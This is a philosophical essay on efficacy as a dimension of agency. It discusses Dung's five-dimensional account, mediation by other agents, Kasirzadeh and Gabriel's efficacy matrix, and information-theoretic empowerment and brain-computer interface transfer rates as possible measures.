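# Efficacy as a Dimension of Agency: Acting on the World Without Mediation

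## The question and the account it comes from

In the philosophy of agency, efficacy is a being's capacity to affect the world through its own goal-directed behaviour, without anyone else having to act to produce the effect. A cat that pushes a door open has efficacy, while a program that suggests a chess move lacks it because a person has to play the move on the board. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) makes efficacy one of five dimensions on which beings can have more or less agency. The article appeared online in February 2024 and in print in *The Philosophical Quarterly* a year later.

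The other four dimensions concern what a being is like: what it pursues, whether it starts its own activity, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. Efficacy seems different, because a being can apparently gain or lose it without any change to its mind. It may still be a dimension of agency, or it may only be a fact about an agent's circumstances.

### What philosophers mean by an agent

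An agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. This definition is far too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that any two things in a causal relation can count as acting on each other, so agents would be everywhere. Philosophers usually use "agency" much more narrowly, to mean the performance of intentional actions.

The narrower usage has roots in Aristotle and Hume, but its modern form comes from Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). On what philosophers now call the standard conception, the notion of action in general derives from the more basic notion of intentional action, and acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson thought that acting intentionally and acting for a reason were the same thing. On their view, a person acts intentionally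 when she has a goal and a view about how to reach it, and acts in a way that makes sense given both.

In a stock example, a woman comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. She meant only to turn on the light, but alerting the burglar is still something she did. For Anscombe and Davidson, it is the same event as turning on the light, under another description. For Alvin Goldman, it is a further action that the first one generates. On both views, an agent can do things she doesn't intend, but only by doing something she does intend.

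Philosophers often pair the standard conception with a causal theory, which they can accept or reject separately. On the causal theory, something is an intentional action when the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. A being then has the capacity for agency if its mental states would cause suitable events, such as movements of its body. Neither the conception nor the theory includes a condition about other people standing between the agent and the result, so an account on which that matters to agency has to add one.

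### From a yes-or-no property to a profile

Most critics of the standard theory think it leaves out something distinctive of human agency, but those who consider simpler creatures object that it requires too much. Davidson held that only humans have the required mental states, because having them takes language. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a notion of minimal agency that bacteria satisfy. They define an agent as a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. They also require a metabolism that maintains itself, which excludes every artificial system so far. Davidson and Barandiaran's group are therefore describing different properties, not just setting different thresholds on one scale.

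One possible reply is that there are several kinds of agency. Another, which produced efficacy as a topic, is to score something on several properties instead of asking whether it is an agent. Dung objects to accounts that count either only humans or nearly all animals and AI systems as agents, and that allow no interesting degrees of agency. With such an account, a researcher can't describe how a bacterium and a scrub jay differ in agency, or how a scrub jay and a language model do. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, defends the dimensional approach on similar grounds and adds that it suits a word that biologists, psychologists and philosophers use so differently.

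The approach is most useful for things that score low. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) describe a sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. A grain of sand might follow the same path in the current, but it has no such claim.

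There is a price, of course. Somebody has to choose the dimensions, and the choice is not neutral.

### Dung's five dimensions

**Goal-directedness** comes first, and the other four dimensions depend on it. A system is goal-directed when it aims for certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them despite disturbance. Dung follows Daniel Dennett in using an undemanding criterion, on which a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli, and a chess engine qualifies too. A pocket calculator does not, because it does not consistently seek any state. Systems score higher if they represent how good various outcomes would be and what each action would lead to, and choose by comparing the two.

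**Autonomy** is the ability to function without intentional outside intervention. At the minimal level, this means starting one's own behaviour, which animals do and a television does not. At the higher level, it means relying more on learning and less on built-in knowledge. Cats score high because they acquire new preferences over their lives and behave in ways nobody specified in advance.

**Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation. All animals and goal-directed robots have at least a little of it.

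**Planning** is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal. A planner must have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching only because they make later ones possible. Dung's animal example is the scrub jay.

The last dimension, which Dung calls **intentionality**, is the ability to act for reasons. He proposes that an agent has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals can too. Dung thus includes the standard conception of agency as one of his five dimensions.

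Dung defines all five without reference to conscious experience, so that disputes about consciousness need not hold up judgements about agency.

A being's scores on the five dimensions make up its agency profile, which one can picture as a point in a five-dimensional space. The profile is the full answer to how much agency something has, and of what sort. But people also say, flatly, that one being has more agency than another, and Dung gives this a precise meaning. Write $s_k(X)$ for the score of a being $X$ on dimension $k$. Then $A$ has higher agency than $B$ when

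$$s_k(A) \geq s_k(B) \text{ for all five } k, \quad \text{and} \quad s_j(A) > s_j(B) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

The rule needs no weights, so nobody has to decide how much planning is worth one unit of autonomy. However, it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, the Go program AlphaGo can plan and a bacterium cannot. But the bacterium acts on its physical surroundings unaided, while AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, so neither has more agency than the other.

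Under this rule, if two beings match on four dimensions, even a slight difference on the fifth determines which has more agency. If one being leads on four but trails on the fifth, the rule ranks neither above the other. Including efficacy therefore affects the rankings and needs its own justification. Dung justifies the list as a whole on the grounds that the resulting account is useful.

A system can score zero on efficacy and still be an agent. On Dung's account, a system fails to be an agent only if it falls below the minimum on every dimension, and in practice goal-directedness decides the matter. He gives the example of a robot that picks its movements at random. He concedes that, strictly speaking, the robot behaves autonomously and efficaciously, since it depends on no one to move or to knock things over. But its behaviour serves no purpose, and he prefers to say that a system without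 goals also scores zero on the other four dimensions. He sees no further conceptual ties among those four, so a being could score high on any one of them and low on the rest.

### Where efficacy comes from

Dung defines a being as having efficacy when "its goal-directed behavior affects the world, without someone else's mediation or intervention". He treats efficacy as a matter of degree, which depends on how much another being, typically a human, has to take part in control.

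He credits the idea to Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a paper on the damage that machine-learning systems may do as their developers hand them more to decide. Its authors decline to define agency as a yes-or-no property and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
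- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human";
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer selects or compiles the papers.

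Efficacy clearly derives from directness of impact, but Dung changed the definition. He replaced "a human" with "someone else", so a robot or an animal can also be the mediator, and "actions" with "goal-directed behavior", which excludes the random robot. He also widened the scope. Chan and colleagues say that their characterisation is for algorithmic systems and does not define agency for humans, whereas Dung applies his to any being. Asking whether a person stands between a system and its effects makes sense in a paper about harm, because that person can refuse to go along. It is much less clear what the same question would show about a human patient.

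Chan and colleagues left autonomy off their list because they thought the word conflates several things worth separating, though they remark that it corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Dung includes both autonomy and efficacy, so he needs to distinguish starting one's behaviour without help from having that behaviour take effect without help. The distinction is reasonable, but the two definitions are similar enough to raise doubt about whether autonomy and efficacy always differ.

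Other authors do not agree on where efficacy belongs. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel include efficacy as a dimension, along with autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, presents their profiles as a further step away from asking whether AI systems are agents. Chai and Railton do not include efficacy in their list of seven capacities, but they define agency itself as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Their seventh capacity, autonomy, is the capacity to exercise the other six without external control or intervention. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, object that AI research still has no standard definition of "agent". They use a dimension of environmental interaction that combines perceiving and understanding the surroundings with changing them. The closest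 of Crook's eight dimensions is embodiment, meaning a physical body in an environment. His main example, a system that recommends videos, scores very poorly on embodiment, yet he argues that such systems contribute to addiction among their users. A definition of efficacy should settle whether that influence is mediated, given that a user chooses each video.

### Two verdicts

Dung applies efficacy to two cases. The first is locked-in syndrome, a paralysis of nearly all voluntary muscles that leaves awareness intact. In the classical form, the patient can still blink and move the eyes up and down. Dung describes people with the syndrome as able to move only to communicate with their eyes. He writes that they are agents and have high values on all the other dimensions, but that their agency is diminished because they lack efficacy. He says this is not true of paraplegics, who have many ways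 of affecting their surroundings directly.

Suppose a stroke leaves a woman with locked-in syndrome but does not change her goals, plans, reasons or initiative. She matches her earlier self on four dimensions and falls below it on the fifth, efficacy, so under the comparison rule in Dung's account she now has less agency overall. The rule does not rank her against a cat, because the cat scores higher on efficacy and she scores higher on acting for reasons.

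The second case is the large language model "when not augmented in some way". It outputs only text, so Dung concludes that it cannot itself intervene on the world and lacks even a minimal degree of efficacy. He also denies that it has autonomy, because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. He does grant that it has the goal of predicting text accurately, and by his own test this is enough to make it an agent in a thin sense.

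Dung puts unaugmented language models at the bottom on efficacy, along with patients with locked-in syndrome, because someone else has to act on what they produce before anything further happens. These models only output text for a reader, and no tool or program executes it. The rating does not cover models with tools, which can send an email as well as draft it. Lassiter and Bent quote a definition from the AI company Anthropic that describes agents as systems whose language models direct their own processes and use of tools.

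Whether he is right depends first on what "without mediation" means, since much ordinary human action also passes through other people before it has its effect. It also depends on whether efficacy is a dimension of agency separate from intention, awareness and autonomy, or instead describes the agent's situation. Even if it is a separate dimension, the verdicts on the patient and the language model could still be wrong.

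## What it means to act without mediation

When a woman raises her arm, nothing outside her body stands between her and the effect. But people do most things through tools, machines or other people, so whether someone acts "without mediation" depends on which of these count as mediators.

It helps to distinguish instruments, go-betweens and targets. An instrument passes on the agent's action without deciding anything. A go-between is another agent who must decide to act before the effect occurs. A target is what the agent aims to change.

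| Action | What stands between agent and effect | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an arm | Nerves and muscles | Part of the agent |
| Pushing a box with a stick | The stick | Instrument |
| Steering a drone | Controller, radio link, motors | Instruments |
| Asking an assistant to open a window | The assistant | Go-between |
| Ordering troops to capture a hill | Officers and soldiers | Go-betweens |
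| Persuading a friend that a bridge is unsafe | Only the words; the friend's belief is the effect | Words: instrument; friend: target |

On Dung's definition, an action is mediated only if it depends on someone else doing something. A drone pilot a thousand kilometres away moves the drone without mediation if nobody else has to act, just as she would move a box with a stick. She also doesn't need to understand the equipment. In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2007) describes a driver who controls a car through the gears, pedals and steering wheel without understanding the combustion inside the engine. He means this as an analogy for how people control their own brains, but it also applies to the drone pilot.

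The assistant is different because she has to understand the request and decide to comply. A general who orders the capture of a hill leaves much more to others. His officers choose the route and the hour, and the soldiers deal with whatever they meet on the way, so others make most of the decisions that lead to the capture.

Persuasion also involves another mind, and the friend may well reject the argument. But the effect is the change in his own belief, not something he passes on to something else. People can't usually adopt a belief at will, so it seems wrong to say that he decides to have it. The same reasoning might apply to someone who reads a language model's text.

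The same person can be the target of one effect and the go-between for another. If the friend is an engineer who then closes the bridge, he is the target of the effect on his belief and the go-between for the closure. One therefore has to name the effect before asking whether it is mediated. The video recommender that Crook describes puts a video at the top of the screen without anyone's help. If its user becomes addicted, however, his own choices of what to watch mediate the addiction, even though he is both the go-between and the victim.

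### Basic actions

Every example in the table begins with something the agent simply does. Arthur Danto called an action basic when an agent does it without doing something else to bring it about. A man moves a stone by moving his hand, but he doesn't usually move his hand by doing anything else. Some actions must be basic, because if everything an agent did required her to do another thing first, she could never begin.

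Danto thought that the man performs two actions, and that his moving his hand causes his moving the stone. Davidson rejected this in "Agency", using the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the killing were a separate action, she would have something left to do after moving her hand, but she doesn't, because the rest depends on the poison. So moving her hand and killing the king are one action, just as turning on the light and alerting the burglar were. Davidson generalises: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

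Davidson means that a person can move the earth, but that in doing so she performs no further action beyond moving her body. Out of context, the sentence can sound as if people never affect anything outside their own bodies, which would leave everyone without efficacy. Davidson conceded in a note from 1979 that it is misleading when read that way.

Dung's definition still faces a difficulty. On Davidson's view, everything that follows a bodily movement is one event causing another, and nearly every effect people care about comes later in such a chain. The poison stands between the queen and the king's death, as a hired assassin would. If every intervening cause counted as mediation, an agent could do nothing unmediated except move, and efficacy would hardly distinguish one being from another. Dung's definition avoids this result only because it refers to "someone else", so its success depends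 largely on whether other agents really differ from other intervening causes.

Some philosophers think an action can include things outside the body. According to an objection on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011), hammering is one extended bodily activity that includes the hammer, as skiing includes the skis, rather than an arm movement that causes the hammer to move. Davidson had discussed the similar case of tying one's shoelaces. Most people can't describe the finger movements involved, or make them without the laces. He replied that they can still say what they do with their bodies, which is to move them in whatever way it takes to tie the laces. This is uninformative, but it still describes a bodily movement.

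The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, objects that there is no sharp line between the body and nature. He asks which side a partly prosthetic arm falls on, or a gun someone always carries. In his view, our basic actions are acts of trying, and the arm is already part of the world, which may or may not respond as we intend.

It doesn't matter who is right about sticks and hammers, because a hammer isn't a mediator whether it is part of the carpenter's action or a separate instrument. But it does matter for other people, who come at the end of McGinn's list of what the body might include, after hair, clothing, tools and machines.

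### Why other agents are a special case

Normally we can describe an agent as doing whatever her action causes. Davidson uses Joel Feinberg's name for this, the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description to include more and more consequences. In a footnote, though, he imagines that Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. Nobody would say that Jones shot Clifford, and people may or may not say that Jones killed him. We readily describe an agent as doing what she causes with a gun, but much less readily as doing what she causes through another person's intentional act.

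Lawyers reason similarly. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that another person's free and deliberate act usually breaks the causal link between an earlier wrongdoer and the harm. The distinction between things and people in a causal chain is therefore well entrenched, but that doesn't explain why it should affect how much agency someone has.

People's unreliability does not seem to explain why acting through an assistant lowers efficacy. An assistant can forget, misunderstand or refuse, but sticks break and drones lose their signal, and a good assistant may be far more dependable than a rusty window catch. If unreliability were the reason, a bad tool should lower efficacy more than a good assistant does.

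Safety, which concerns Chan and colleagues, is a more serious reason. But whether a person could stop an effect is about how well other people are protected from the agent, and they could be well protected even from someone with a great deal of agency.

I think the best justification starts from goal-directedness.

A goal-directed agent adjusts its actions until it achieves its goal. When a woman pushes a box with a stick and the box catches on a stone, she changes the angle herself. But when a general orders the capture of a hill, his soldiers do most of the adjusting. The capture depends on their goal-directedness as well as his, so it makes sense to credit less of it to him. On this reasoning, efficacy reflects the agent's own share of the control over an effect.

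Dung's standard for being an agent is so low that bacteria meet it. Yeast must meet it too, so a baker who makes dough rise would be relying on other agents. A drone that holds its position in the wind would also count as an agent, because it maintains a state despite disturbance. But a pilot who replaces a drone that drifts with one that doesn't can do more than before, so it would be strange to say that she loses efficacy.

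The simplest fix is to count another agent as a mediator only if it can understand what the first agent wants and decide whether to do it. An assistant can do this, and arguably so can an AI system that refuses some requests, but yeast and a drone that only corrects for wind cannot. The fix doesn't fully fit the justification, because a sophisticated autopilot may do more of the adjusting than an assistant who follows instructions exactly. But it does explain why the window and the hill belong together in the table, without the drone.

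### Proxies, partners and effective power

Even with this narrower notion of a mediator, a great deal of adult life is mediated. Bandura (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, distinguishes three modes of agency. People exercise individual agency where they can control things themselves. They exercise proxy agency when they influence others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act on their behalf. In collective agency, people pool what they have and act in concert. (Bandura mostly uses "efficacy" for a person's belief that she can produce effects by her actions, which is not what Dung means by it.)

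People often use a proxy because they have no alternative, as when they need an appendix removed. But Bandura has also pointed out that people hand over things they could do themselves, because they don't want to acquire the skills or carry the responsibility. Using a proxy therefore doesn't show that someone can't act directly. Efficacy in Dung's sense is a capacity, so a rich man who always has his butler open the windows may have as much of it as the butler.

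Bandura doesn't treat proxy agency as a lesser form. He defines being an agent as intentionally producing certain effects by one's actions, and getting a surgeon to operate is one way to do that. He also holds that people everywhere need all three modes in daily life. Collective agency is particularly awkward for Dung's definition. If two friends carry a piano upstairs and neither could lift it alone, neither has any efficacy over where the piano goes, although the pair plainly does.

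The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen draws a related distinction in his work on freedom. A person has control over an outcome when she brings it about herself. She has effective power when the outcome happens because she would choose it, even if someone else brings it about. Suppose a host knows that his guest dislikes fish, so he cooks lentils without asking her. She did nothing to bring this about, but he would have cooked something else if her tastes had been different.

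Philip Pettit, in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, presents Sen's conception of freedom as having a direct and an indirect form, and connects both with an agent's control. He also distinguishes active from virtual control. Roughly, someone has virtual control when things go her way without her doing anything, but she would step in if they stopped. For example, an employer has virtual control if he says nothing while his assistant airs the room but would speak up if she forgot.

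Effective power explains why it often seems not to matter who opens the window. If an assistant reliably opens it whenever her employer wants it open, as the personal assistants of some disabled people do, he lacks very little that a person with working arms has. But effective power can't simply replace efficacy in an account of agency, because it requires no action. A patient under anaesthetic has effective power if the surgeon follows her wishes, even though she isn't exercising agency at the time. The employer, however, acts when he asks for the window to be opened, and his request makes the difference.

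### A ruler and a corporation

A king whose only public acts are speaking and signing depends on officials to move armies and raise taxes. If he is healthy, he still scores well on Dung's definition, because he could push open a door if he wanted to. If he were bedridden and could only speak and sign, he could still order his garden paved over, but he would have less efficacy than his gardener, who can dig and prune unaided.

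Some of what the king does is still unmediated. When he signs a decree, it becomes law immediately, without an official having to decide to make it law. His subjects then have a new duty whether or not they comply with it, though signing the decree doesn't collect the tax. The decree takes effect only because people generally accept his authority, but a stick also works only under conditions that its user didn't create.

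The officials' decisions also vary in how much they matter. If they weigh each order and ignore some, the king depends on their judgement. If it would never occur to them to refuse, he controls the outcome almost as firmly as a pilot controls a drone. In either case, a king who orders a massacre can't excuse himself by saying that soldiers carried it out. That would displace responsibility onto others, which Bandura includes among the ways people absolve themselves of harm they have caused. An agent can therefore score low on efficacy and still be fully responsible for what happens.

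A corporation is a harder case because it has no body of its own. Dung has to address it, since he wants an account of agency to allow for groups and cites Christian List and Philip Pettit on them. List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, partly because its judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose a company will build a factory if there is enough demand and the site is safe. One director believes both, another believes only that there is demand, and a third believes only that the site is safe. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and the company builds the factory although two of its three directors think the conditions for building it are not met.

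People do everything the company then does, from signing the lease to pouring the concrete, and even its decision to build consists of directors casting votes. An agent needs basic actions to start from, and the company has none if all these people count as "someone else". It would then have no efficacy at all. So if the company does anything, at least some of what its members do must count as the company's own action. When an authorised director signs the lease, the company signs it, and her signature is to the company roughly what an arm movement is to a person.

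Employees are still not much like arms, because an employee can understand an instruction and decide not to follow it. That makes a clerk look like a go-between, while the argument from basic action makes him look like part of the company. Dung's definition doesn't settle which he is, because it includes no rule for who counts as someone else when one agent consists of others. A sensible rule would go by role. A clerk who does what his job requires acts as part of the company, whereas an outside contractor or a customer is a go-between. By that rule, a large company has plenty of efficacy. Similarly, the king's officials are parts of the state but go-betweens for the king.

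### Directness and reach

The comparison between the king and his gardener sounds absurd mainly because "efficacy" suggests how much someone gets done. It is less puzzling if we separate directness from reach. An effect is direct if no other agent's decision comes between it and the agent's behaviour. An agent's reach is how much changes as a result of what it does. The gardener can do more things directly, but the king has far greater reach.

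Acting directly and having a large effect do not imply each other. A man who snaps a twig and an engineer who opens the gates of a dam both act directly, but the man changes almost nothing and the engineer may flood a valley. A child who asks for a glass of juice needs someone else's help for a very small effect. A video recommender directly changes only what is on a screen, but it influences the habits of everyone who uses it.

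Dung defines efficacy in terms of directness, but his explanation also brings in reach. He says that a being is more agentic if its behaviour "does not require support by others to matter", and how much behaviour matters depends partly on how large its effects are. One of his examples also mixes the two. He gives AI systems that act in videogames a low score for efficacy because their environment is only virtual. But no human has to make their moves for them, so their effects within the game are direct, even though they lack reach outside it.

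## Scales and measures of efficacy

Dung scores videogame AI as low on a three-level scale based on how far another being, typically a human, has to be in the control loop. A system lacks even minimal efficacy if the human is fully in the loop, meaning the system only presents information and the human acts on it. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment itself while a human "on the loop" supervises, corrects and assists it. It has high efficacy if it can act directly and successfully on the physical world to achieve its goals, with no human assisting or monitoring it.

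The wording of the top level is too strict because it rules out any monitoring. Suppose an engineer watches a warehouse robot for a year and never touches the controls. The robot does exactly what it would have done unwatched, yet it no longer qualifies for high efficacy. Under Dung's definition, efficacy depends on whether someone else mediates or intervenes, and an idle supervisor does neither. It makes more sense to count only supervisors whose corrections the robot needs. The word "successfully" is also odd, since a robot that drops half its boxes acts just as directly as a skilful one.

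### A matrix of impact and environment

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a finer scale, intended for people who regulate AI systems. The paper defines efficacy as a system's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. The score depends on how much control the system can exercise within its environment and how much that environment matters to human life and well-being.

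They distinguish four levels of impact. At the lowest, a system only observes and changes nothing. A system with minor impact can take few actions, or its actions have small, local and temporary effects. Intermediate impact means substantial and lasting change, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment.

The environments are of three kinds. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through humans who interpret its outputs, make decisions or act. In a physical environment, it acts on tangible objects without human mediation, and the results may be irreversible. Combining impact and environment gives a score from E.0 to E.5:

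| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that only observes always gets E.0. Any other system's score is the sum of its points for impact (one, two or three) and for environment (zero if simulated, one if mediated, two if physical). A system that has to work through people therefore scores one point lower than one that acts physically with the same impact, whereas on Dung's scale it gets no credit for efficacy.

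Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic and accept that the weights may need adjusting. They also suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might be worth adding.

They score four systems: AlphaGo gets E.1, ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chatbot gets E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4. Newer models have since replaced both language models, but the scores still show how the matrix is supposed to work and how much it leaves to judgement. AlphaGo gets E.1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game and can't change the rules, though its complete mastery of the game might suggest comprehensive impact and a score of E.3.

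Claude's tools are hard to place for a different reason. An order that a program sends to an online shop fits none of the three kinds of environment, since it is not simulated, it may not need a human to approve it, and the program itself moves no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some capacity to shape the world more directly.

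### Why the rankings disagree

Dung gives a videogame AI low efficacy and a text-only language model none, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank AlphaGo below ChatGPT-3.5. AlphaGo isn't quite comparable to a videogame AI, since a person had to place its stones when it played on a real board. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess it inside the simulated game, where it makes its own moves.

Dung agrees with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that a chatbot without tools needs a human before it can change anything physical, and that a game-playing system can act within its game. They disagree about what should count toward efficacy. Dung credits the game AI for directness, since nobody has to make its moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale mostly tracks reach, meaning how consequential a system's effects are, so they credit the chatbot because it can influence what people think and decide, which matters more than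 the result of a game.

This suits their purpose, because they describe the scores as levels of potential impact and therefore of risk. They expect a system's efficacy to rise dramatically when a company builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users. On Dung's scale, the number of users makes no difference, because a text still needs a reader to act on it, however many people read it.

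The scales differ in the opposite direction for self-driving cars. Waymo has the highest score of the four systems, although people monitor its cars remotely and the cars may request help in unusual situations. A literal reading of Dung's levels would give such a car low efficacy, the same as a videogame AI.

The matrix doesn't track consequence consistently either, because directness also raises a system's score. A robot vacuum cleaner has a minor impact on a physical environment, so it should get E.3 and outrank ChatGPT-3.5, even though it probably doesn't have more effect on human life. A regulator might still find the matrix useful for a rough first sorting, but couldn't tell from a score of E.3 whether a system acts directly or has a large effect through others.

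### Empowerment

Both scales require someone to judge a system's level. For the level of control, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest instead measuring empowerment, a quantity from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for something that any animal or robot might usefully pursue, whatever its body or surroundings. They wanted to measure what sugar does for a bacterium, status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, which is to give each of them more options.

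Counting the available actions won't do, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore ask how much information an agent's actions can carry into what it later perceives:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions, and $S$ is what its sensors register afterwards. The entropy $H(S)$ measures, in bits, the uncertainty about the observation, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, $I(A;S)$. It is zero if the action makes no difference to the observation. It equals $H(S)$ if each action always produces its own distinct observation, because knowing the action then removes all the uncertainty.

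The maximum runs over $p(a)$, the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Consider a woman who always turns left at a certain junction. Her turns carry no information because they never vary, but the maximum takes into account that she could turn right. Empowerment thus measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it usually does. Efficacy in Dung's sense is also a capacity.

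A measure of efficacy needs more than a correlation between actions and observations. People who carry umbrellas are often on wet streets, but the umbrellas don't make the streets wet. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore treats each action as an intervention, which is like handing out umbrellas at random and seeing whether the streets change.

When every action has one certain outcome, the formula for empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze that can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. The agent has 25 possible two-action sequences, but on open floor these end on only 13 different squares, so its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only six squares, which gives about 2.6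 bits.

### A worked example

Few real effects are certain, and noise lowers empowerment. Suppose that an agent has a single choice to make and later sees what came of it. If it chooses between two options and gets the corresponding outcome with probability $p$, whichever option it chooses, its empowerment is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The 1 is the one bit that a perfectly reliable yes/no choice would carry. The other two terms are zero or negative, and they subtract the uncertainty that errors introduce.

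| Case | Calculation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four movements that always work | $\log_2 4$ | 2 bits |
| A yes/no signal that a helper misreads one time in ten | $p = 0.9$ | 0.53 bits |
| Yes/no advice that a reader follows seven times in ten and otherwise reverses | $p = 0.7$ | 0.12 bits |
| Text that nobody reads | No action changes the outcome | 0 bits |

Reliability falls from 90 per cent for the signal to 70 per cent for the advice, but more than three quarters of the information is lost. At 50 per cent, no information would be left, because the outcome would no longer depend on the advice.

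A reader who always did the opposite, however, would give the adviser a full bit, because the adviser could get either outcome by recommending the other one. The measure depends on how predictably the reader responds to the advice, whether or not she obeys it. What she does when she doesn't follow the advice therefore matters too. If she tossed a coin on those three occasions in ten instead of reversing the advice, the outcome would match it 85 times in a hundred and the adviser would have 0.39 bits.

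On Dung's scale, the signaller and the adviser both score zero if they can affect the outcome only through someone else. Both have empowerment above zero, however, and one has more than four times as much as the other.

### Information transfer in brain-computer interfaces

Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces already use a quantity of the same kind. These devices turn recorded brain activity into commands or words, and a common way to compare them is the information transfer rate:

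$$\mathrm{ITR} = \frac{B}{T}, \qquad B = \log_2 N - (1-P)\log_2(N-1) + (1-P)\log_2(1-P) + P\log_2 P.$$

$B$ is the information per selection in bits, $N$ is the number of available targets, $P$ is the probability that the device selects the right one, and $T$ is the time per selection. As *Information Bottleneck as Optimisation Method for SSVEP-Based BCI* points out, $B$ is a special case of the mutual information between the target the user meant and the target the device selected. With two targets it becomes the formula from the worked example, so an interface that gets a yes/no choice right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits per selection. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies the general formula to a system with ten targets and four seconds per selection, which has a theoretical maximum of about 0.83 bits per second.

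The transfer-rate formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want any target and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If errors are spread evenly, choosing all the targets equally often also sends the most information, so the transfer rate is the maximum used to define empowerment, divided by time. The transfer rate measures information only as far as the device's selection, while empowerment measures it as far as what the user perceives. This difference disappears for a user who can see the screen clearly.

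The transfer rate can still be misleading. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, imagine people who type the same ten characters in ten minutes but make different numbers of errors. Each error requires two extra selections, one to delete the wrong character and one to choose again. With a grid of 36 characters, a typist who makes no errors has a rate of about 5.2 bits per minute, while one who makes and corrects two errors has a rate of about 5.4. The second typist's rate is higher because she made more selections, even though both produced the same text in the same time.

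Speier and colleagues propose measures that account for how often each letter occurs in English and for patterns in the errors. When they recalculated the results of eleven published studies of communication devices, the choice of measure affected the findings of six. That choice is likely to matter at least as much in comparisons between a patient, a robot and a chatbot.

### What empowerment leaves out

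The definition of empowerment doesn't specify who or what stands between the action and the observation, so a dependable assistant adds to a person's empowerment just as a dependable tool does. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports simulations in which an agent's empowerment fell when it dealt with another agent whose behaviour it couldn't predict, so agents that maximised their own empowerment avoided collisions with others. But an unpredictable wind would lower empowerment for the same reason. Empowerment therefore reflects unreliability in both people and things, and a measure of directness would have to distinguish between them.

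The number of distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about, expressed in bits, doesn't measure how much depends on them. A Go board has 361 points, so a player's first move can carry $\log_2 361$, or about 8.5 bits. An engineer who decides whether to open a dam has only one bit, but much more depends on that decision.

The formula for empowerment doesn't include goals. Salge and colleagues see this as an advantage because they can apply the same measure to any agent in any situation. But a robot that moves at random can have as much empowerment as one with a purpose, since the maximum doesn't depend on how the robot actually chooses its movements. On Dung's account, such a robot has no efficacy. One could first check that a system pursues goals and then measure its empowerment, but having more options doesn't always help with a goal. For example, one good job offer helps more in a salary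 negotiation than several poor ones.

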